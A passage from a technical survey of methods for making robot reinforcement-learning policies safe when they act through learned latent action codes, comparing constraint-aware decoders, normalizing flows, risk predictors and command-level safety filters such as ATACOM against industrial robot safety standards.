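where a larger $\alpha$ spreads the choices out more. Without this term, simulated agents in a small navigation test got stuck against a wall, even though they stayed within the data support. The policy generates each code in many small steps, and a technique called adjoint matching trains it without differentiating through all of them. Across 40 benchmark settings, LASER came within 5% of the best method's average success rate in 34.

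By the same formula, a penalty that subtracts 0.5 from the value of some codes would make them $e^5$, or about 150, times less likely relative to the others at LASER's usual setting of $\alpha = 0.1$. The policy would still choose them occasionally, but it could never choose codes that the designer had cut out of the ball.

### Why demonstrated behavior can still be unsafe

The benchmarks for these three methods measure reward or success, not safety violations. *LASER* warns that support constraints don't guarantee safe behavior, since the data may contain unsafe actions and the decoder can make errors.

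A trained policy can often take unsafe actions that are rare in the data. Suppose that in 1 of 100 recordings, the arm takes a shortcut that passes too close to someone's face. A policy that imitates the data would take the shortcut about 1% of the time. A policy that only has to stay within the support of the data can take it every time, and will if the shortcut earns more reward. Not having to match the frequencies in the data helps when most of the demonstrations are mediocre, but it also makes the constraint a weak safety measure.

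The data may also lack information that the demonstrator used. People move a full cup slowly and an empty one quickly. If the camera can't see into the cup, both speeds are within the data's support for the same image, and a policy rewarded for speed will move a full cup quickly and spill the drink.

Decoder error can make an action unsafe even if every demonstration is safe. If someone demonstrates a movement at 0.24 m/s under a limit of 0.25 m/s, a decoder that is off by 0.02 m/s can exceed the limit.

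### Exploring with codes and finishing with commands

Swaminathan and Hazra (2026), in *SPAARS*, use codes to make live trial and error safer. They train a decoder on demonstrations and freeze it. The robot then explores by choosing codes, with a bonus for reaching unfamiliar states, while a second policy, $\pi_{\text{raw}}$, learns to copy the decoded commands. When the bonus levels off and the copy is accurate, control gradually passes to the second policy:

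$$a = (1-\alpha)\, D(s, \pi_z(s)) + \alpha\, \pi_{\text{raw}}(s), \qquad \alpha: 0 \to 1.$$

Here $\alpha$ is the share of control that the second policy has.

They make this switch because a policy limited to codes can't produce commands that the decoder is unable to reproduce. Their bound on the lost performance takes three steps:

1. In each state, take the best possible command $a^*$, encode it and decode it again. The result differs from $a^*$ by at most $\varepsilon$.
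2. Assume that a change of size $\delta$ in the command changes its value under the best policy by at most $L_Q\,\delta$. The decoded command then loses at most $L_Q\,\varepsilon$ in value, and the best available code loses no more than that.
3. Add up this loss over all steps, with the discount factor $\gamma$. The sum $1 + \gamma + \gamma^2 + \dots$ equals $1/(1-\gamma)$, so

$$J(\pi_a^*) - J(\pi_z^*) \le \frac{L_Q\, \varepsilon}{1-\gamma},$$

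where $J$ is the expected return, $\pi_a^*$ is the best policy over commands and $\pi_z^*$ is the best over codes.

With $\gamma = 0.99$, the possible loss is 100 times the loss in one step, though Swaminathan and Hazra expect the actual loss to be much smaller. The steps above use $\varepsilon$, the largest error for any state and command. Swaminathan and Hazra also give a version that uses the average error on the data and assumes that the data cover near-optimal behavior. That assumption is demanding, because the average can be low even when the decoder reproduces a few rare but important commands badly.

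The reported results cover only return. In a simulated kitchen with four tasks, a version with codes for command sequences reached 0.825 of the maximum return, against 0.75 for an earlier method. It started at about 0.70 because it had already learned a policy over codes from the recordings, while the earlier method started near zero. A version with single-command codes scored 92.7 on the hopper and 102.9 on the walker, compared with 66.3 and 78.3 for a purely offline method. The hopper's return dipped while control shifted from codes to commands.

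Swaminathan and Hazra describe exploration with codes as "safe by construction", provided the demonstrations are safe. But they formalize this condition as a minimum on the demonstrator's expected return, which a demonstrator who performs well on average but occasionally hits something could meet. Without a count of violations, the experiments can't show whether exploration with codes is safe.

The later switch also removes any protection that the codes provide. Once $\alpha$ reaches 1, the robot no longer uses codes, so masking them has no effect. Halfway through the switch, the robot executes an average of two commands. If one goes left around an obstacle and the other goes right, the average may go straight into it. In another version, the system compares the two policies' estimated values at each decision and uses the second policy when its estimate is clearly higher. In a simulated maze,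 it used the second policy mostly near the goal, where precision helps. A safety rule for either version would have to apply to the commands as well as the codes.

### Learning which codes are risky

Zhang and Guo (2025) counted violations in *Skill-based Safe Reinforcement Learning with Risk Planning*. Each of their codes, called skills, represents a sequence of ten commands. A network estimates $P(c=1 \mid s,z)$, the probability that choosing skill $z$ in state $s$ leads to a violation.

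The recordings contain few violations, and a skill that didn't cause one may still have come close. Zhang and Guo therefore treat the pairs of states and skills that led to a violation within ten steps as risky and all the others as unlabeled, not as safe. If a share $\kappa$ of all pairs is risky, the training loss is

$$\kappa\, L_1(\text{risky}) + \max\big(0,\; L_0(\text{unlabeled}) - \kappa\, L_0(\text{risky})\big).$$

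$L_1$ is the average error when the correct answer is "risky", and $L_0$ is the average error when it is "safe". The unlabeled pairs include some risky ones, so the subtraction removes their estimated contribution and leaves the error on the pairs that really are safe.

To choose each skill, a planning step draws 512 candidates from a Gaussian fitted to the policy's suggestions, keeps the 64 with the lowest predicted risk, and fits a new Gaussian to those. After six rounds of this, it draws one skill from the final Gaussian, and the robot executes that skill's action sequence. The risk predictor continues to learn from the outcomes.

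They tested this on four simulated robots for a million steps each. Depending on the robot, a violation meant falling over or hitting its head on the ground, and either one ended the attempt. The table shows reward per step divided by the total number of violations, multiplied by 1,000 and averaged over three runs, and higher values are better.

| Robot | Zhang and Guo | SMBPO | Recovery RL | CPQ |
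|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 23.54 | 28.68 | 13.12 | 11.80 |
| Cheetah | 173.72 | 147.00 | 146.30 | 92.25 |
| Hopper | 8.86 | 5.74 | 7.10 | 6.21 |
| Humanoid | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.71 | 0.38 |

Doubling the reward improves this ratio as much as halving the violations, so the ratio alone is a poor measure of safety. On Ant, SMBPO had the best ratio even though it never learned to earn much reward. The violation counts are given only as curves. In these, Zhang and Guo's method earns more reward with fewer violations than Recovery RL on all four robots. Their method still had violations, and its planning step always returns a skill, even if every candidate is risky.

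They also removed the risk predictor and the planning step but kept the skills. Both robots in this test, Ant and Hopper, then earned substantially less reward at the same number of violations. Choosing among demonstrated skills was therefore not enough, and the gain came largely from estimating which skills were risky in the current state.

Li and Maulik (2026), in *SALSA-RL*, look for a warning sign in the way codes change over time. They encode the last command as a code and use a matrix $A$, which depends on the state, to compute the next one:

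$$z_{t+1} = \big(I + A(s_t)\big)\, z_t.$$

The warning sign is a spectral radius of $I + A(s_t)$ above 1, where $I$ is the identity matrix and the spectral radius is the largest absolute value of a matrix's eigenvalues. If the same matrix were applied repeatedly, codes would typically grow when the spectral radius is above 1 and shrink toward zero when it is below 1.

A simulated lunar lander was trained to hover in place. Spikes in this measure came several steps before crashes, while the lander's path still looked normal and its thrust was within limits. In one of four example runs, the lander entered a large unstable region and then crashed.

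Li and Maulik call the signal a diagnostic, not a guarantee of physical safety. A spectral radius above 1 is normal at some points in a walking robot's stride, and one near 1 is normal for balancing a pole, so a fixed penalty on these values could punish good control. Codes can also grow briefly when the spectral radius is below 1. For example, a matrix with rows $(0.5, 10)$ and $(0, 0.5)$ has a spectral radius of 0.5 but turns the code $(0, 1)$ into $(10, 0.5)$.

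### When optimization pushes codes away from the data

On a simulated four-legged robot in a maze, Ki and colleagues tested whether stronger optimization leads a policy to codes that the robot can't carry out faithfully. They trained a policy to choose codes that a critic, a network that estimates value, scored highly for reaching a goal $g$:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\big[-f(s, \pi(s,g), g) + \alpha \lVert \pi(s,g) - z \rVert^2\big].$$

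Here $f$ is the critic's score and $z$ is the recorded code. A lower $\alpha$ puts more weight on the score and less on imitation.

They measured the distance from each chosen code to the nearest code sampled from an imitation policy in the same situation. They also decoded the chosen code, executed the command and used the inverse model to encode what had happened. The distance between the chosen and resulting codes shows how faithfully the robot carried out the choice. As $\alpha$ fell, both distances grew and success dropped sharply.

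The paper's own method, LAPIS, trains the policy to imitate the recorded codes that the critic scores above a threshold, and never adjusts a code to raise its score. A policy trained with more weight on these high-scoring codes stayed closer to the imitation policy's codes than the score-maximizing policy did. On three tasks with the same simple type of policy, direct maximization succeeded in 4 to 11% of trials and filtering in 16 to 43%.

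Strict filtering isn't always best. Another way of selecting codes with the same critic succeeded in 89% of maze trials, compared with 49% for LAPIS, but in 33% of cube-moving trials, compared with 62% for LAPIS. The test also doesn't prove that poor execution caused the collapse, since critics too are less reliable far from the data.

These results suggest a problem with penalizing codes, though this is an inference, since Ki and colleagues didn't penalize any codes for being unsafe. With a penalty, the policy maximizes something like $f(s,z,g) - \lambda\, c(s,z)$, where $c$ is the estimated risk. If the best recorded code is risky, training pushes the policy away from it, perhaps toward a code that nobody recorded in that state. The risk estimate has no data for that code and may be close to zero. If the robot can't carry out the new code, the policy would choose fewer penalized codes,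 but the robot would behave less predictably.

The designer can avoid this by reweighting the recorded codes:

$$\pi'(z \mid s) = \frac{\omega(s,z)\, \pi_\beta(z \mid s)}{\sum_{z'} \omega(s,z')\, \pi_\beta(z' \mid s)}.$$

In this formula, $\pi_\beta$ is the policy over codes that matches the recordings, and $\omega$ is a weight that can be zero. Reweighting can't give probability to a code that had none. Ki and colleagues proved that if higher-value codes never get lower weights than lower-value ones, the expected return can't fall in the decision process built from the recorded codes. Replacing the reward with minus the safety cost gives a similar result: if riskier codes never get higher weights than safer ones, the expected cost can't rise. For example, if three equally common codes have expected costs of 0, 0.1 and 0.5, giving the third a weight of zero and the other two equal weights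 lowers the average cost from 0.2 to 0.05.

A trained network only approximates the reweighted policy, so it can still output other codes. If every recorded code in a state has a weight of zero, the rule that Ki and colleagues use falls back on the original policy, while a safety system would need something like a braking command.

### Evidence from labeled and unlabeled data

Only one of these methods learned its codes mainly from recordings without motor commands.

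| Source | Data for learning the codes | How the codes are used | Main measurements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues | Recorded commands | Limited to a box | Return |
| *LASER* | Recorded commands | Limited to a ball | Success |
| Im and colleagues | Recorded commands | Limited to a sphere | Success |
| Swaminathan and Hazra | Recorded commands | Exploration, then a switch to commands | Return |
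| Zhang and Guo | Recorded command sequences | Planner picks low predicted risk | Reward and violations |
| Li and Maulik | Random commands or a trained agent's | Warning signal | Signal before crashes |
| Ki and colleagues | Mostly unlabeled video | Imitation of high-value recorded codes | Success |

When codes are learned from recorded commands, the decoder is trained directly to reproduce those commands. When codes are learned from video, the decoder is often trained on far fewer labels, so the good results with labeled data probably overstate how well the same restrictions would work there.

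The main experiments in these seven papers don't directly compare constraining the codes with constraining the commands. Such a test would apply the same safety constraint, such as a speed limit, to the codes in one run and to the commands in another, with the same task and decoder. It would count the violations and the harmless actions blocked in each run.

The closest comparison has no safety constraint. Ki and colleagues ran the score-maximizing method on real commands, with labels for all the data, and on codes, with labels for 5%. In the maze, it succeeded in 95% of trials with commands and 11% with codes. LAPIS did better with codes, moving the cube successfully in 62% of trials, compared with 45% with commands. Because the amount of labeled data also differed, it is hard to say how much of either gap comes from using codes instead of commands.

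## Can a latent space be built in which every code is permitted?

Instead of forbidding codes, a designer can train the decoder so that no code leads to a forbidden command. Take the robot hand that must never be on course to reach the table in less than two seconds, which limits its speed to $h/2$ at height $h$. With the decoder

$$v = D(h,z) = \tfrac{h}{2}\,z, \qquad 0 \le z \le 1,$$

every code obeys the rule at every height. Code 1 means 0.5 m/s at a height of 1 m and 0.125 m/s at 0.25 m, so the meaning of a code changes with the state on purpose.

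For a general decoder $f$ and latent space $\mathcal{Z}$, the goal is

$$\{f(s,z) : z \in \mathcal{Z}\} = \mathbb{A}_\varphi(s) \quad \text{for every state } s.$$

A latent space in which every code is permitted needs a decoder that turns every code into a safe command and can produce every safe command. A decoder that always brakes might meet the first requirement but would be useless. The generator mask that Stolz and colleagues tested uses a formula to map every code to a safe command, but it requires the set of safe commands to be convex. A neural network can handle sets with more complicated shapes, but it meets both requirements only approximately.

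### When the designer can write the constraint down

Brahmanage, Ling and Kumar (2024), in *FlowPG*, used a normalizing flow, which is a network made of reversible steps. Each step leaves the first $d$ coordinates of its input unchanged, and shifts and scales the others:

$$x_{1:d} = z_{1:d}, \qquad x_{d+1:D} = \big(z_{d+1:D} - t(z_{1:d}, s)\big) \odot e^{-k(z_{1:d},\, s)}.$$

Here $t$ and $k$ are small networks that also receive the state, and $\odot$ multiplies coordinate by coordinate. Because the first $d$ coordinates don't change, a program can recompute $t$ and $k$ from the output and undo the step. Six such steps turn a code into a command.

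The flow learns from examples of permitted commands, which a program can generate from the constraint without any demonstrations. Fewer than 5% of randomly drawn commands were valid in the two tasks where Brahmanage and colleagues checked, so they instead simulated a particle that moves freely inside the permitted region but can't leave it, and recorded a million of its positions as examples.

They then measured validity by decoding 100,000 random codes and counting how many produced permitted commands. They measured coverage by running permitted commands backward through the flow and counting how many had a code in the allowed range, from −1 to 1 in each coordinate.

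| Task | Constraint | Codes that give a valid command | Valid commands that have a code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-joint arm | Total size of the command | 99.98% | 97.85% |
| Running cheetah | Total joint power | 97.25% | 78.01% |
| Hopper | Total positive joint power | 87.89% | 81.61% |
| Walker | Total positive joint power | 86.58% | 83.58% |
| Bike sharing | Number of bikes, station capacity | 85.56% | 82.35% |

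The distribution of the latent codes affects how reliably they give permitted commands. When the codes came from a Gaussian, those near zero tended to give permitted commands, while those far from zero often gave forbidden ones. Codes far from zero are rare in random samples, but a policy trained for reward may choose them often. Brahmanage and colleagues therefore used a nearly uniform distribution, which has no rare codes inside the allowed range.

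The flow still gives some forbidden commands, and an optimization program projects each one to the nearest permitted command, but this happens less often than it would without the flow. The flow also helps the policy learn. Under a speed limit of 0.2, projection turns both 0.8 and 0.9 into 0.2, so a small change in the policy's output doesn't change the command, and the policy can't learn from it. With the flow, different codes give different commands. FlowPG trained two to three times as fast as NFWPO, an earlier method that solves optimization problems during training. FlowPG's returns were similar to NFWPO's on the cheetah, hopper and walker and higher on the other two tasks.

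#### Training from violations

Generating valid examples can be difficult for complicated constraints. In a later paper, Brahmanage, Ling and Kumar (2025), in *Leveraging Constraint Violation Signals For Action-Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, trained the flow from a measure of how badly a command breaks the rules. If the constraints are $g_i(a,s) \le 0$, the measure is

$$\text{CV}(a,s) = \sum_i \max\big(g_i(a,s),\, 0\big),$$

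which is zero for a permitted command. Training minimizes

$$\mathbb{E}_{s,z}\Big[\lambda\, \text{CV}\big(f(s,z), s\big) - \log\Big|\det \frac{\partial f(s,z)}{\partial z}\Big|\Big], \qquad \lambda = 1000.$$

The first term pushes commands into the permitted set, but a flow could make it zero by mapping every code close to a single safe command. The second term prevents this through the determinant, which measures how much the flow expands a small region of codes. The loss is therefore lower for flows that spread the commands out.

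The table shows the percentage of training steps on which each policy proposed a forbidden command, before any projection. The second column gives the best of three methods that use optimization instead of a flow.

| Task and constraint | Best without a flow | FlowPG | Flow trained from violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arm, disc | 16.47 | 0.03 | 1.70 |
| Arm, thin ring | 95.50 | 24.79 | 0.01 |
| Hopper, power | 3.25 | 4.93 | 0.25 |
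| Hopper, power and torque | 2.14 | 53.91 | 2.42 |
| Hopper, thin shell | 74.10 | 32.29 | 2.18 |
| Walker, power | 4.50 | 16.40 | 2.41 |
| Walker, power and torque | 3.00 | 47.80 | 1.55 |
| Cheetah, power | 9.73 | 61.10 | 5.04 |

Returns were comparable to those of the projection methods. The new flow did especially well on the ring and the shell, which aren't convex.

The violation rate also depends on which codes the policy chooses. On the cheetah task, a policy trained with the SAC algorithm proposed forbidden commands in 5% of steps and reached a return of 9,181, while one trained with DDPG proposed them in 35% of steps and reached 8,171. The SAC version includes a term that pulls codes toward zero, where most of the flow's training samples lay. Without that term, violations rose on nearly every task. Testing a decoder on random codes is therefore not enough, because a policy trained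 for reward may favor the codes on which the decoder fails.

Brahmanage and colleagues also tried constraints on the next state. They had no formula for these, so they collected data with a random policy and fitted a model that predicts the next state's constraint value from the current state and the command. In two spaceship navigation tasks, 12% and 11% of training episodes still ended in a violation. Projection couldn't prevent these violations because it relied on the same approximate model.

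#### Learning every feasible command first

*Action Mapping for Reinforcement Learning in Continuous Environments with Constraints* (Theile, Dirnberger and colleagues, 2024) describes a method that needs only a program that accepts or rejects a command in a given state. A network called the feasibility policy turns random codes into commands. The program tests slightly altered copies of these commands, and training pushes the network to produce every accepted command equally often. A second policy then learns the task by choosing codes.

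They tested this on two simulated tasks, with three training runs for each method. In one, a seven-joint arm had to reach a target pose among up to 20 obstacles. Action mapping earned slightly more reward than projection and caused fewer violations, but still some. They then added a rule that kept the arm still whenever a command was rejected, which is always safe for this idealized arm because it has no inertia. This version had no violations and earned the most reward.

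The other task was to steer an aircraft that can't stop or turn sharply. The test of whether a command was permitted was approximate, since it looked about two time steps ahead and checked 64 points along the path. Action mapping clearly outperformed projection on this task. It did little better than ordinary SAC when the test checked only 4 points, and increasing the number beyond 32 made little difference. Action mapping was also faster, taking 2.3 milliseconds per decision on a graphics processor, compared with 10.9 for projection.

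Action mapping can represent two separate ways around an obstacle, but more training can't stop it from producing some forbidden commands between them. Suppose a robot can steer between −1 and −0.5 to pass on the left, or between 0.5 and 1 to pass on the right. If the decoder varies continuously with the code and can produce both −0.5 and 0.5, the codes between them must also produce every value in that range, including 0, which leads into the obstacle. Theile and colleagues therefore expect some forbidden commands whenever the permitted set is disconnected. Their network keeps the share of such codes small. A designer could avoid them altogether by adding a separate left-or-right choice to the code.

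#### A competitor without a flow

A system can also keep an ordinary policy and draw commands from it until one passes the test. *Efficient Action-Constrained Reinforcement Learning via Acceptance-Rejection Method and Augmented MDPs* (Hung, Sun and Hsieh, 2025) bases its method, ARAM, on this idea. The accepted commands follow the same distribution as those of a masked policy. If a share $p$ of the policy's commands is valid, finding a valid command takes $1/p$ draws on average, so the search may take a very long time with an untrained policy.

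To raise $p$, they train the policy in a modified world where a rejected command leaves the state unchanged and incurs a penalty $K$. If the best policy in this world chose a forbidden command in some state, it would stay there forever, for a total discounted value of $-K/(1-\gamma)$. A permitted command is worth at least $-\gamma K/(1-\gamma)$, because rewards are never negative and the worst case is a penalty at every later step. This is better by $K$, so the best policy never chooses a forbidden command, however small the penalty. An ordinary penalty doesn't guarantee this, because the forbidden command still takes effect and can earn a reward.

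A trained policy only approximates the best one. Across eight tasks, ARAM's policy proposed valid commands 72% to 100% of the time. Its rate was higher than FlowPG's on six tasks, equal on one and lower on one. It also tended to earn more reward, and on the cheetah task it produced a million commands in 57 seconds, compared with 211 seconds for FlowPG.

FlowPG's results vary a lot between papers. Hung and colleagues found that 78% of its commands were valid on the cheetah task, while a 2025 paper from FlowPG's developers reports about 39% for the same constraint, so these comparisons don't settle which method is best. But ARAM shows that a method can perform well under a known constraint without a special latent space. ARAM mainly needs a test of whether a command is valid, and the flow methods need the same test to catch their remaining errors.

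### When safety has to be learned from examples

Some rules are hard to write as a formula for motor commands. In *SAFER*, Slack, Chow and colleagues (2022) trained a simulated arm to lift objects out of containers without touching the sides, using only small camera images. They had a million steps of recorded commands from 40 such tasks, each labeled with whether the arm touched the container.

Training the decoder only on safe recordings does not reliably make unsafe commands unlikely. Training raises the likelihood of the recorded commands. Unsafe commands don't appear in the loss, so their likelihood falls only because total probability must equal one. In unfamiliar states, the result depends on how the network generalizes, and flows sometimes give unfamiliar data a higher likelihood than their training data. Slack and colleagues tested PARROT, an earlier flow trained on safe, successful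 recordings, and found that it gave many unsafe commands a high likelihood.

SAFER uses the unsafe recordings too. Its training maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}_{c}\big[\log p(a_{\text{safe}} \mid s, c) - \lambda \log p(a_{\text{unsafe}} \mid s, c)\big] - D_{\text{KL}}\big(q(c \mid \Lambda)\,\|\,p(c)\big).$$

The first term raises the likelihood of safe commands, and the second lowers the likelihood of unsafe ones. The variable $c$ summarizes the last 16 images, $\Lambda$, which may show an obstacle that the current image doesn't. The last term keeps $c$ close to a simple prior distribution.

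A policy then trained for 50,000 steps on each of six tasks by choosing codes. The table compares SAFER with PARROT, with a version of SAFER trained without the unsafe examples, and with an agent that learned from scratch.

| Task | Violations from scratch | Violations, PARROT | Violations, SAFER without unsafe examples | Violations, SAFER | Success, PARROT | Success, SAFER |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
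| 1 | 2,045 | 6,332 | 5,929 | 610 | 0% | 21% |
| 2 | 876 | 307 | 1,576 | 51 | 13% | 87% |
| 3 | 1,055 | 13 | 1,039 | 10 | 26% | 89% |
| 4 | 2,736 | 541 | 5,056 | 455 | 16% | 28% |
| 5 | 2,188 | 2,414 | 2,796 | 1,707 | 34% | 54% |
| 6 | 756 | 932 | 2,085 | 7 | 6% | 83% |

PARROT caused more violations than learning from scratch on three of the tasks, and SAFER without the unsafe examples did so on five. The agent that learned from scratch almost never lifted an object, so it may have reached into the containers less often. Comparing SAFER with and without the unsafe examples avoids this problem, and adding the examples reduced violations on every task.

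Slack and colleagues argue that, for some bound $\eta$, all codes with coordinates between $-\eta$ and $\eta$ are safe. Their proof assumes that in every state, every safe command is much more likely under the decoder than every unsafe one, which is close to assuming the result. It also treats likely commands as those with codes near zero, which doesn't follow in general because a command's likelihood under a flow also depends on how much the flow stretches the space around it. In the experiments, they chose a bound that allowed up to 15% unsafe actions because tighter bounds prevented the arm from completing the task.

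#### Weighting commands by their future cost

Koirala, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Safety-Constrained Policy Approach for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning*, train the decoder on both safe and unsafe recordings, but give each command the weight

$$\exp\big(\lambda\,(V_c(s) - Q_c(s,a))\big).$$

$Q_c(s,a)$ is the estimated future cost after the command, and $V_c(s)$ is a reference value for the state. With $\lambda = 1$, a command that adds 2 to the expected cost gets a weight of 0.14, so it still has some influence on the decoder. One version, LSPC-S, draws random codes from a small range around zero. The other, LSPC-O, trains a second network to increase reward by choosing codes in such a range.

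They tested both on 28 driving and robot tasks from DSRL, a benchmark for offline safe reinforcement learning. The table gives average reward and cost, where a cost of 1 equals the limit. BC-Safe imitates only the safe recordings, and FISOR treats safety as a hard constraint.

| Task group | LSPC-O: reward | LSPC-O: cost | BC-Safe: reward | BC-Safe: cost | FISOR: reward | FISOR: cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
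| Driving | 0.72 | 0.29 | 0.18 | 0.58 | 0.36 | 0.08 |
| Safety Gymnasium | 0.40 | 0.27 | 0.38 | 0.51 | 0.30 | 0.11 |
| Bullet Safety Gym | 0.54 | 0.20 | 0.52 | 0.82 | 0.39 | 0.03 |

LSPC-O stayed within the limit on all 28 tasks, while BC-Safe exceeded it on four. But the limit applies to the total cost of an episode, so a policy can stay within it and still have some violations. Random codes from the restricted range could also break the limit. On a walking task, LSPC-S, which uses such codes, had a cost of 1.28, while LSPC-O, which is trained for reward, had a cost of 0.02.

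Koirala and colleagues also prove a bound on how far the expected cost can exceed the limit $\kappa$:

$$V_c^{\pi} \le \kappa + \frac{\sqrt{2}\,C_m\,\big(\sqrt{\varepsilon_1} + \sqrt{\varepsilon_2}\big)}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

$C_m$ is the largest cost of one step, $\varepsilon_1$ limits the divergence between the learned policy and the safe policy that the decoder represents, and $\varepsilon_2$ limits the divergence between that safe policy and the best one. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the factor multiplying the square roots is about $14{,}000\,C_m$, but the total discounted cost can't exceed $100\,C_m$. The bound is therefore useful only if both divergences are about 0.00001 or less.

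#### Narrowing the range near danger

A fixed range of codes is equally cautious everywhere. Keswani, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance*, adjust it to the state in a method called FOCAL. A network estimates $\hat V_h(s)$, the worst violation that lies ahead even if the robot acts as safely as possible. The value is −1 if no violation is in reach and positive if one is unavoidable. FOCAL draws codes from a Gaussian with standard deviation

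$$\sigma_z(s) = \text{clip}\big(-\hat V_h(s),\ \sigma_{\min},\ 1\big).$$

The codes have a standard deviation of 0.9 when $\hat V_h = -0.9$ and 0.3 when $\hat V_h = -0.3$, provided $\sigma_{\min}$ is at most 0.3. At the smaller standard deviation, the decoder tends to give its most typical commands, and learned estimates of danger and reward filter the results.

During training, FOCAL uses each recorded step to adjust the decoder toward higher reward if the state appears safe, and toward smaller violations if it doesn't. It leaves out recorded commands that look dangerous in a safe state. Unlike SAFER, FOCAL doesn't explicitly lower the likelihood of these commands, so the final filter may have to catch some of them. Keswani and colleagues report that FOCAL met the cost limits on every DSRL task they tested, with returns that matched or exceeded those of other methods.

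### Errors, missing commands and new rules

Even a small error rate matters over a long run. If 99.98% of codes are valid, as on FlowPG's arm task, and the policy picks codes at random, the chance of at least one forbidden command in 1,000 steps is about 18%. The system still needs to check each command and replace any forbidden one with a safe substitute.

Missing commands can also be a safety problem. On the cheetah task, 22% of the permitted commands had no code. If a decoder cannot produce hard braking, a robot may be unable to avoid a collision even though every code satisfies the command limits. This is a concern because the most forceful commands often lie at the edge of the permitted set, and Theile and colleagues note that their training method tends to keep commands away from that edge. A designer should therefore test coverage of emergency commands separately.

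A new rule usually requires a new decoder. If the speed limit drops from 0.25 to 0.15 m/s, a decoder trained for the old limit will still output speeds that are now forbidden. Retraining the decoder may take minutes or hours and changes what the codes do, so the policy may need retraining too. The designer can avoid retraining by making the limit an input to the decoder, but only for changes that someone anticipated. The designer can change ARAM's test for commands immediately, although the policy may then propose more commands that fail it.

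### What a small labeled set could add

None of these decoders can learn its constraint from unlabeled video alone. FlowPG and action mapping need a rule or a test for motor commands, while SAFER, LSPC and FOCAL need recorded commands with safety labels.

For a known command limit, this may not matter much. The designer can train a flow on generated commands, without any robot recordings, and place it after the decoder for video codes. If $D$ is that decoder, with its output rescaled to the flow's input range, the robot executes

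$$a = f\big(s, D(s,z)\big).$$

The only labeled recordings needed would then be a few to train $D$. Nearly every video code would give a permitted command, but if a code represents a forbidden change, the robot would do something other than make that change. None of these papers tested this combination.

A few labels are much less useful when the rule itself has to be learned from examples. Ten successful demonstrations show some safe commands but not where commands become unsafe, and they may not contain any violations. Someone would have to record failures deliberately, perhaps in simulation. A small set of examples is also weak evidence that a finished decoder is safe. If 200 independent trials produce no violations, the true violation rate could be as high as 1.5% at the usual 95% confidence level. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 trials without a violation.

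People could also label video for visible accidents, such as spills, without knowing the motor commands. The inverse dynamics model would give each clip a code, and a loss like SAFER's could teach a policy to avoid the codes from accident clips in similar scenes. It wouldn't teach the decoder which commands are safe, and it would miss dangers that don't show on video, such as excessive force.

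## What does checking the motor commands guarantee, and what does it miss?

A filter on motor commands computes $\varphi(s,a)$ from the state and the proposed command. The test does not use the code $z$ or the decoder, so the command can come from a latent policy, an ordinary network or a person with a joystick. If $\varphi$ is correct, the induction argument for safety covers all three, as well as a policy that is still learning. *Data-Driven Synthesis of Probabilistic Controlled Invariant Sets for Linear MDPs* (2026) computes filters from recorded data and wraps them around any learning algorithm the designer chooses.

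Checking the motor commands avoids several of the problems with forbidding codes. If retraining swaps codes 3 and 5, or someone fits a new decoder, a list of forbidden codes may become wrong, but a filter that caps the hand's speed at 0.25 m/s still enforces that limit. Decoder errors can't break the limit either, because the filter tests the command the decoder produced. The guarantee still depends on the robot model, the state estimate and the designer's rule.

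### Limits in millimeters per second and newtons

Safety rules for industrial robots already use physical units. The 2025 version of ISO 10218, the main international standard, requires the reduced-speed function to keep the robot at or below 250 mm/s, according to the machinery-safety firm IBF Solutions. Jacek Taczała, a product manager at the robot maker Mitsubishi Electric, lists the limits for the standard's lower-risk class of robots: a mass of 10 kg, a force of 50 N and a speed of 250 mm/s. The 50 N limit applies to the force the arm is able to exert. The standard has separate force and pressure limits for collisions with people, according to the sensor maker SICK's *More safety for humans and machines*.

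A program can check a speed cap from the robot's own joint readings. But speed and separation monitoring, a method listed in iTeh Standards' *Robotics — Safety requirements*, also requires measuring the distance to the nearest person.

Force is harder to check if the commands are displacements, as they are for ELA's arm. Suppose the hand is told to move 5 mm into a surface. If the hand and surface together resist with 2 N per millimeter, the force is 10 N, but at 20 N per millimeter it is 100 N. The same command can therefore produce a force within a 50 N limit or far above it. A filter would need a model of the contact, or the designer could limit the motor torques in the lower-level controller that turns displacements into forces.

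The standard also specifies how reliable the speed limit must be. IBF Solutions gives the default as performance level d, which means less than one dangerous failure per million hours of operation. On its easiest task, FlowPG's decoder turned 0.02% of random codes into forbidden commands. At ten commands per second, that would be about seven forbidden commands an hour, so a learned decoder is far too unreliable to serve as the speed limit by itself.

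According to ISO (2025), Part 2 of the standard, which covers installing robots in workplaces, doesn't apply where the public or non-working adults have access. A designer of a household robot can use its numbers but can't assume they are sufficient around children.

### Reshaping commands with ATACOM

Robot foundation models are large networks that learn from recordings of many robots and tasks. Tölle, Gruner and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Safe Robot Foundation Models Using Inductive Biases*, put a safety layer called ATACOM after two of them. The layer requires the robot's current state and a model of its motion in the form

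$$\dot s = f(s) + G(s)\,a,$$

where $\dot s$ is the rate at which the state changes. In any given state, the command must affect this rate linearly. That sounds demanding, but for an arm that takes joint velocities as commands and has joint angles as its state, the equation is simply $\dot s = a$.

The designer must also write every constraint as a known function $g(s) \le 0$ with continuous derivatives. For a joint with angle $q$, for example, the limit is

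$$g(q) = \left(\frac{q-\bar q}{\Delta q}\right)^2 - 1 \le 0,$$

where $\bar q$ is the middle of the joint's range and $\Delta q$ is half its width. The layer uses the derivatives to work out how each command would move the robot toward a limit or away from it.

For each constraint, ATACOM adds a slack variable $\mu \ge 0$ that measures the remaining room, so that $g(s) + \mu = 0$. The combinations of state and slack that satisfy this equation form a surface, called the constraint manifold. Motion along the surface keeps the equation true. The layer makes the slack change more and more slowly as it approaches zero, so that it can't become negative. The command the robot executes is

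$$a_{\text{safe}} = a_{\text{drift}}(s) + a_{\text{err}}(s) + B(s)\,a.$$

The matrix $B(s)$ redirects the proposed command $a$ so that the robot moves along the surface. The term $a_{\text{drift}}$ compensates for motion that would happen without any command, and $a_{\text{err}}$ brings the robot back if a disturbance has pushed it over a limit. Because $B(s)$ changes with the state, the same network output has different effects in different states, as with a continuous mask.

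The foundation model produced commands 15 times per second, and the layer recomputed its terms 60 times per second. At 0.25 m/s, the hand moves about 17 mm between model outputs but only about 4 mm between layer updates.

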